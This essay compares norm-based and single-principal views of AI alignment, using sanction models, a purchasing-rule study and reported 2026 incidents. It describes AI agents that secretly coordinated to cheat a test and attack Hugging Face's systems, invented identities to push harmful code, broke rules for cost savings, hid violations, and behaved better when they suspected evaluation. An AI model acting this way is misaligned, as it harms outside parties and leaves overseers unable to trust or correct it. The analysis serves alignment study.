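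Treating the national legislature as one of the chieftains would not help the module from Sarkar and colleagues. The legislature says to accept the family, but the townspeople criticise anyone who does, so the module would soon learn to ignore the legislature. In the original experiment, ignoring such a chieftain counted as success.

The essay answers this by treating authorities as nested. For example, the US constitution lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly, but doesn't let it violate federal anti-discrimination law. An agent that understood this would see that the town has no authority to overrule national housing law.

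The essay distinguishes normative competence from "normative compliance". A compliant agent keeps to the community's classifications whether or not anyone is likely to catch and punish it. The essay measures compliance by "sanction regret", the discounted number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those of an agent that follows the group's equilibrium policy. Refusing the family adds to the agent's regret under national standards, but accepting the family adds to it under the town's. Someone has to decide whose classification applies before anyone can measure compliance.

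### More than one authority

Divided authority, which Leibo and colleagues also favour, is a good answer here. A national regulator could require that letting agents log their decisions, which is easier with software than with people. With the figures above, refusing the family becomes the worse choice once the chance of a fine exceeds 6%, and the regulator can bring that about without changing anyone's mind in the town.

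Deferring to a higher authority corrects a bad norm only if that authority has the better rule. The US Supreme Court upheld state segregation laws in 1896 and didn't reject segregated schools until 1954, so an agent that deferred to it would have accepted them for decades. Having several authorities makes it more likely that one will object, but it doesn't help when they all share the same prejudice, or when the agent's owner can choose which one it consults.

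People sometimes change an unjust law by breaking it openly. The essay says a competent agent should be able to tell a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake, but it doesn't explain when an agent should make such a challenge. It also says that AI agents shouldn't act on their own political views. This limit is sensible because few people would want millions of machines deciding for themselves which laws to break. But the limit leaves reform to people, who may then have to overcome machines that enforce the existing rule.

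### Asking what people would agree to

A contractualist asks which arrangement the affected parties would accept, whatever they currently punish. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest scoring an arrangement *x* by the product of everyone's gains,

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*),

where Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*) is how much better off person *i* is than with no agreement. The product is zero if anyone gains nothing, so an arrangement can't score well by leaving someone out.

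Applied to the town, the method rejects total exclusion but might accept segregation:

| Arrangement | Landlords' gain | Family's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flat for the family | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A flat in any street | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A flat only in the worse streets | 5 | 3 | 15 |

With these invented numbers, segregation wins because the landlords' prejudice counts as an ordinary preference and because the family, which would otherwise have nowhere to live, gains a lot from any flat. Levine and colleagues note that one could instead look for an arrangement that nobody could reasonably reject. The family could reasonably reject segregation, but a system using this test has to judge what is reasonable, which is a moral question that observing a community's sanctions can't settle.

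Real negotiation among everyone affected is usually too slow, so Levine and colleagues propose several substitutes. A system might simulate the negotiation, work out what would happen if everyone followed a rule, or apply a rule that people have already agreed on. It picks the method with the highest expected benefit minus the effort involved. Suppose the system estimates that following the usual rule would yield a product of 12 at an effort of 0.1, and that simulating a negotiation would yield 13 at an effort of 2. The net values are 11.9 and 11, so it follows the rule. If its estimates come from watching the town, it may underestimate how much the excluded family would gain from a different rule and never check.

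Even so, contractualism, unlike learning from sanctions, gives a system a reason to question a norm that everyone enforces. The results of contractualism depend on whether somebody represents the excluded people fairly, which may require asking them.

### Assistants that hold their users back

Another reply is that norms improve over time, and a system that keeps learning will improve with them. Once the landlords stop punishing agencies that obey the law, the letting agent will stop refusing families. On this view, the system follows reform but doesn't start it. It might also slow reform down, a concern raised in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026).

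The paper's mathematical model pairs each person with a personal AI assistant. At each step, the assistant's picture of its user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values move towards those of their neighbours, and towards the "environment", meaning the values that work best under current social conditions, at rate *w*. The assistant pulls the user back towards its slightly outdated picture at rate α. The paper calls α "alignment strength", though it measures the assistant's influence on its user.

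If the environment changes at a steady pace, and one leaves out neighbours and random variation, the user ends up

(1/*w*)(1 + α/λ)

steps behind it. The next table uses the paper's default values for *w* (0.05) and λ (0.1). The last column applies to an extension of the model in which the environment is partly made up of institutions that follow people's values. It assumes that they do so at a rate of 0.05 and shows how fast the environment then changes, relative to how fast outside conditions push it.

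| Influence α | Steps behind under steady change | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change | Speed of social change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | 20 | 14 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 25 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 14% |

Tomašev and colleagues call the effect in the last column "double stagnation", in which assistants slow people down and those people slow down the institutions they shape. Users have little reason to stop using their assistants, because in the model their trust depends on how well the assistant matches their values. With steady change at the default speed, the match is so close that users use their assistants more than 99% of the time.

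In a simulation, people whose assistants strongly influenced them were still poorly adapted 120 steps after a sudden change. The paper calls this "value lock-in", but in the simplified equations adaptation is only delayed, though for a long time. About 37% of the gap remains after 120 steps, and the gap keeps shrinking if nothing else changes.

The harm follows largely from the model's assumptions. The assistant can only pull users towards their past values and can't tell them anything new, so any influence slows their adaptation. An assistant that explained to the letting agency why the law had changed might help it adapt faster. The model also treats distance from the environment as a failure to adapt. If a society turned crueller, the people who held out longest would get the worst scores. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resistance can be a moral necessity.

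They propose that an assistant reduce its influence when its user is far from the environment and, at the same time, update its picture of the user faster. If it only reduces its influence, its picture stays out of date, and the assistant later pulls the user back. But to do either, the assistant has to know which values suit current conditions, and people in the divided town disagree about that.

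Local norms can also disappear in the model. When social ties are strong enough, two groups that would do best with opposite values both end up with the average, which suits neither. A developer who sets values centrally can cause a similar effect even when social ties are weak.

### When machines join in enforcement

The assistants in this model influence their users but don't punish anyone. Machines that enforce norms could preserve a norm that most people have abandoned. Suppose AI agents make 40% of the decisions about whether to boycott an agency, and they join whenever most decision-makers joined the last boycott. Human support then falls to 30%. Total participation is still

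0.6 × 30% + 40% = 58%,

so the machines keep going. The boycott ends only when human support falls below about 17%. If the machines had learned only from people's decisions, they would have stopped as soon as human support fell below half.

Machines that never punish would weaken norms, much like the earlier robots that ignored the dress code. If machines that trade with anyone replace people who would have refused to trade with a known cheat, cheating becomes less risky. The essay therefore argues that AI agents should take part in enforcement, so that people still have a reason to obey the law.

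AI agents can also change norms suddenly, because many may run on the same model. In experiments with human groups, committed minorities of about a quarter of the group have overturned simple conventions. If one company's model handled a quarter of the town's lettings, an update might end the discrimination or start a new kind without a vote by the town's residents. The comparison is loose, since the people in those experiments had no money at stake and no prejudice about the choice.

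Some norms may come from AI agents rather than people. *SCARCE* (2026) reports that AI coding agents working together over many rounds developed lasting practices that nobody had given them. The practices differed between models. In one run, behaviour that the paper classes as "reputation" appeared in 30% of rounds with Claude Opus 5 but in 1% with GLM-5.2. A system that learns norms from a public record would learn such practices too, unless the record shows which reactions came from people. The certificates proposed in the essay could help by identifying the AI agents.

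## Agents with hidden aims or too much power to be sanctioned

Certificates and public records influence an AI agent only if bad conduct then makes the agent worse off. Economists who study deterrence express this as a simple condition. Let *G* be what an agent gains from a violation, *S* what it loses if the group sanctions it, and *p* the chance that somebody notices the violation and imposes the sanction. An agent that cares only about its own payoff complies when

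*p* × *S* > *G*.

In the poisoned-berry game of Köster and colleagues, a sanctioned agent loses 35 points. A violation that gains 10 points is therefore unprofitable on average if the chance of a sanction exceeds 29%, but one that gains 40 points is profitable even if the group catches every offender. If the group also takes back the gain, a violation is deterred when *p*(*S* + *G*) > *G*, where *p* is the chance of a sanction, *S* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. A 54% chance is then enough to deter the 40-point violation. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps late is equivalent to an immediate loss of only 13 points, so the penalty alone deters even the 10-point violation only if the chance of a sanction is about 78% or higher.

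Under the norm-based proposal, a system learns what other people won't tolerate, which helps when its instructions leave something out or when its principal doesn't bear the harm. The proposal helps much less with a system that can prevent others from sanctioning it, or one that behaves well only until it can.

### Fines in a purchasing department

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested deterrence on twelve language models, mostly open ones of the kind that companies adapt for internal use. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a toner cartridge supplier. Its prompt mentioned a state regulation on environmental certificates. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

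These are the percentages of trials in which five of the models chose a certified supplier:

| Model | Certificate required, no fine mentioned | Certificate required, audit "unlikely", fine $2,400 | Certificate optional, audit "likely", fine $7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 71 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 18 |
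| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 27 |

The deterrence condition predicts these results badly. Ten of the twelve models always obeyed the rule when no fine was mentioned, although a model that only weighed costs would have bought from the cheapest supplier. Mentioning a small fine cut Gemini's compliance by two thirds, whereas the condition predicts no change or a slight increase. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they treated it as a price.

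The large fine should deter a cost-minimising buyer whenever the chance of an audit exceeds one third, but Gemini complied in only 18% of trials. That result is harder to interpret because the prompt also told the models that certification wasn't mandatory.

Some models follow some rules without any threat, and a threat can weaken that habit by leading the model to weigh the expected penalty against the gain from breaking the rule. Its choice then depends on the size of each.

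### Escaping notice

An agent can lower *p*, the chance of a sanction, by hiding what it does. Suppose that hiding cuts *p* from 50% to 10%. If the sanction is 35, hiding saves the agent 14 points on average, so it will put up to 14 points' worth of effort into hiding. If the group doubles the sanction to 70, hiding saves 28. Heavier sanctions deter more violations, but they also give the remaining violators more reason to hide. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of recent AI incidents, cites experiments of this kind, in which models' reasoning became harder to monitor when researchers penalised them for what they wrote in it.

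Concealment was rare in the purchasing test. Across more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasons 96% of the time. However, the two models with the highest share of violations in which they did not mention the rule were among the four most compliant overall. A company that picks the model with the fewest violations may therefore get one whose violations are harder to find.

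### Sanctions that take nothing away

Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't value either by default and may not care about stigma. Developers could try to make agents value these things, but an agent that valued its own money might put it ahead of its principal's interests, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

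The simulated learners in the berry game don't raise this problem because the sanction directly reduces the reward they are learning to maximise. A language model in use usually has fixed weights, so it can react to a sanction it reads about, but the sanction doesn't change its dispositions unless a developer retrains it. Language models also seem to use sanctions differently from people. In the public-goods game of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the amount it gave in the next. Some agents punished the most conspicuous contributor at the start of the game, before there was any history to react to.

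Communities can also restrict what an agent may do or exclude it from the network in which it deals with others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists both options, with harsher measures after repeated violations. These measures work even on an agent that has no preferences, since an agent without access to a payment system can't misuse it. But they require people to keep the power to cut the agent off.

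### When the group can't afford a boycott

An agent's power to escape sanctions depends on how badly the group needs it. In the earlier example from Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer who values proper delivery at 16 will join a boycott if the public scheme condemns at least half of what that buyer regards as cheating. If delivery is worth 20 at the same price, the scheme has to condemn all of it. Above 20, the buyer won't join under any scheme, because even one period without the seller is too great a loss.

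An AI system that ran a country's logistics or wrote most of a company's software would be in the same position as that seller. Its customers might agree that it had broken their rules and still keep using it. A very capable system might also gain so much from a single violation that no later sanction could outweigh the gain, for example if it took permanent control of its own servers.

Leibo and colleagues want institutions that would keep any one system or coalition from dominating. An advantage of this approach is that it also covers a dictator with an obedient AI system, a case that would count as a success if alignment meant only obedience to a single principal. But the institutions have to act before the balance of power tips, so they depend on the chance of detecting a system's growing power in time.

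Readers pressed this point when Leibo and colleagues posted their argument on an AI alignment forum. One commenter expected fully autonomous, superhuman AI before 2028 and thought people would not stay in control for long afterwards. On that view, people need an AI they can trust with their lives when it acts entirely on its own, and a theory of how to make chatbots polite in context does not address that need. Leibo and colleagues replied that rudeness in chatbots is only the current form of inappropriate conduct, and that the possible harm will grow as people hand over more decisions, until it is as large as the harm considered by any other theory of AI safety. They expect lessons from governing chatbots to apply to far more capable systems.

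The reply addresses the size of the harm, but the commenter was worried about control. A theory can classify a takeover as extremely inappropriate without providing a way to stop it.

### Norms that need no enforcement

Another commenter hoped that a superintelligent system would follow human norms even after it became too powerful for anyone to sanction. People do something like this. Most adults don't steal from a friend's empty house, and fear of the police has little to do with it. If *m* is the loss an agent feels from breaking a norm, whoever finds out, the condition for compliance becomes

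*p* × *S* + *m* > *G*.

With *m* at 50, an agent passes up a gain of 40 even when nobody could catch it. The internal motive matters most where sanctions fail, so whether the proposal works for very capable systems depends almost entirely on that motive. The same commenter added that getting such a system to follow norms isn't necessarily very different from giving it a bare minimum of human values, such as not killing people. If so, the norm-based proposal faces the same problem that conventional alignment research started with.

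The simulations don't solve that problem, because their designers set the motive directly, as with the pseudoreward. Developers of a language model can only add a penalty to the training objective. Training then adjusts the network towards behaviour that earned reward, and more than one motive can produce that behaviour.

Suppose training puts a system in 100 situations where a violation would gain it 10 points. Monitors catch and fine every violation in 90 of them and none in the other 10.

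| What the system learns to do | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never violate | 0 |
| Always violate | 1,000 − 90 × 35 = −2,150 |
| Violate only where monitors can't see | 100 |

If the system can tell which of the ten situations are unmonitored, training favours violating the norm only in those situations over honest compliance. Otherwise, its best choice is never to violate the norm, so it looks exactly like a system that has internalised it. The difference shows only later, when the system becomes capable enough to recognise the unmonitored situations.

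Leibo and colleagues have an answer that doesn't involve reward: in their theory, preferences come from experience. Someone who grows up with rock music and goes to rock concerts comes to see herself as a rock fan, and then chooses rock. In the same way, a model trained on human conduct might keep acting as a decent member of society without calculating anything. This theory fits the models that obeyed the bare purchasing rule. It also fits how fragile their obedience was, since a sentence about a fine was enough to make some of them cut costs instead, and earlier experiments showed that further training on reward can weaken a model's cooperative habits.

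A forum commenter raised a deeper difficulty, which is that seeing others follow norms is not enough to make someone adopt them. Hunters watch the animals they kill follow norms, but don't adopt those norms themselves. Exposure shapes people's morals, but their biology influences whose norms they take up. For an AI system, training has to supply that influence, so asking whether the system has internalised its society's norms is much the same as asking what it learned to want.

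### Why good conduct in tests is weak evidence

Developers mostly try to answer that question by watching how a system behaves, which is less reliable if the system can tell when they are watching. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for instance by withholding information that mattered to a task. The training taught models to reason about written principles before they acted, and it reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, models acted covertly less often when they suspected a test than when they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

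The problem has already affected safety assessments. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so frequently said it was being evaluated. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) states more generally that if a system can behave differently in tests and in use, no finite amount of test behaviour can prove which kind of system it is.

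Tests can't prove that a system isn't pretending, but they can change how likely it is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is only pretending. If a pretending system would recognise every test, a thousand passes leave the chance at 10%. If it would miss one test in a hundred and give itself away each time, 300 passes bring the chance down to about 0.5%. So the most useful tests are those that a system can't tell from ordinary use.

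A model that behaves better in tests is also not necessarily scheming. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a system that serves different goals in different settings from one that has simply overfitted to the style of its tests, though their behavior looks the same. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the scheming explanation. Even when a prompt stated that the model was serving real users, the measured probability that it took the exchange for an evaluation was between 15% and 55%. A model that suspects a test nearly everywhere can't be neatly switching between behaving well in tests and badly with real users. This is only mildly reassuring, because good conduct that rests on a mistaken suspicion could end when the model learns to tell tests from real use.

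All of this applies equally to a system that serves one principal and to one that follows a community's norms. A community can catch some violations more easily than a single developer because it has more observers and they see the system in ordinary use, but they too see only its conduct.

### Harm to people outside the arrangement

The proposal applies better to another kind of danger. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Lemieux and Abouzeid group this with other incidents from the same year. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model released a harmful software package that 15 outside machines installed. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and some invented identities to persuade a volunteer software maintainer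 to accept harmful code. Other agents, on ordinary data-gathering tasks, probed public data providers for weaknesses when normal requests failed.

The single-principal picture counts the harm to Hugging Face only to the extent that the principal, OpenAI, minds it. Defenders of the picture can reply that it covers these cases well enough, because OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack anyone, and the agents disobeyed instructions to solve their tasks by a specified route. But if OpenAI had approved of the intrusion, the agents would have been obedient and Hugging Face would have suffered the same harm.

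Lemieux and Abouzeid define deviance as a departure from a rule held by a particular audience, such as the user, the developer or the outsider whose systems the agent touched. These audiences can disagree, so a developer's opinion that a departure was acceptable doesn't settle the matter for anyone else. Lemieux and Abouzeid object to the word "misalignment" partly because it keeps attention on the developer rather than on the platforms and victims who could also have stopped the agents. In the case of the invented identities, the volunteer prevented the harm by refusing the code, acting as a bystander who enforces a norm, much as Hadfield and Weingast describe.

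Lemieux and Abouzeid's recommendations rely little on deterrence. They draw on criminologists who take the supply of likely offenders as given and ask who could have guarded the target or managed the place. They also borrow the sociologist Robert Merton's idea that people improvise when a group stresses a goal but blocks the legitimate ways of reaching it. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face case were given tasks that were impossible as specified. One remedy is to let an agent report that a task can't be done, without counting the report as a failure. This seems useful whatever the agent's motives are. Lemieux and Abouzeid present their theories as plausible readings of 18 incidents that came to light, and don't claim to have tested them.

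### Agents with rules of their own

The same incident also provides the best evidence against relying on norms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and within days they had built something like a small society. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

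The agents had conventions for claiming ownership of a shared resource, asking others to hold off, and vetoing a plan. One agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to another, but the owner didn't answer. The first agent looked up what an agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The agents also pressured one another. One had promised to sacrifice its own chance of success in an experiment that would inform the rest, then tried to put it off. Another urged it to keep its word, and it gave in, reasoning that "continuity and fairness says go".

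The agents cooperated to cheat on a test. They hardly free-rode, and many shared what they found even though doing so didn't help with their own task. They cooperated much more than the learners in the river game did.

The agents also knew that outsiders' norms forbade the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that it was out of scope, and one gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. Some raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

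The agents' own rules occasionally protected outsiders. One agent realized it could email a real researcher to request access to some data, and asked the group for consent. Another vetoed the plan as manipulation of a person outside the test, and the first agent obeyed. The agents thus used an institution they had invented to enforce a human norm, during an attack that broke much more important ones.

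Social pressure does not fully explain the attack. In an automated classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hours, 97 were seeking information about how their work would be scored, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers. The agents shared a goal before they shared norms, and the norms helped them pursue it. OpenAI had also trained them to collaborate with other agents in some settings, according to one of its researchers. To read the records, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, including copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that these agents had misled them.

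Even so, the incident undermines the proposal's assumption that bystanders will act as a check. If 20 agents see a violation and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If the 20 are copies of one model that all make the same decision, the chance is 5%. A sanction of 35 points would deter violations that gain up to about 22 points in the first case, but less than 2 points in the second. A large society of AI agents can therefore provide very little oversight unless its members differ from one another or people review the record.

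### One instruction under both framings

The single-principal picture is about whether a system does what its principal wants, while the norm-based picture is about how it should treat everyone else. These are different questions, but the two pictures conflict when the principal's instruction breaks a norm.

In the purchasing test, a manager with a tight budget asked the assistant to put savings first. Models often dropped the legal rule in response, and extra governance instructions reduced the problem without removing it. Dropping the rule is plainly wrong under the norm-based picture. It is also wrong under the single-principal picture, because the principal is the company, whose legal department had added the rule to the prompt, and a manager can't waive state law. The assistant should choose the certified supplier under either picture, and the models failed to do so reliably.

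A case without a law separates them better. Suppose a user tells an assistant to reserve tables at six restaurants for the same evening, so that she can choose at the last minute and cancel the other five. Nothing forbids this where she lives, but restaurants lose money from it and most people think it rude. She knows all that and wants it done anyway. Three assistants might respond as follows:

| Assistant | If the restaurants compare bookings | If they can't |
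|---|---|---|
| Reliably does what its user wants | Books six tables | Books six tables |
| Reliably follows the local norm | Books one table | Books one table |
| Follows the norm only to avoid sanctions | Books one table | Books six tables |

The first two assistants differ in whose wishes count. On this point the views conflict, because an assistant can't book both one table and six, and someone has to decide how far a user may impose on strangers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's version is a compromise in which the user sets the task and the community's norms limit how the assistant carries it out.

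The last two assistants have the same instructions about norms and differ only in the goals they learned. Nothing in the norm-based picture makes the second more likely than the third, and a restaurant that can compare bookings will never find out which one it is dealing with. To tell them apart, a developer needs the methods emphasised in the single-principal picture, such as tests the system can't recognise as tests and ways to examine its internal workings.

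The pictures can therefore be combined, provided we specify what happens when norms and oversight conflict. An assistant can reasonably decline an instruction because of a norm, since the user can then book the tables herself. It is much more dangerous for a norm to make the assistant carry on after its overseers have told it to stop. The agents on the message board also had commitments to honour and peers who depended on them, and an agent that ranked those norms above an order to stop would have kept going.
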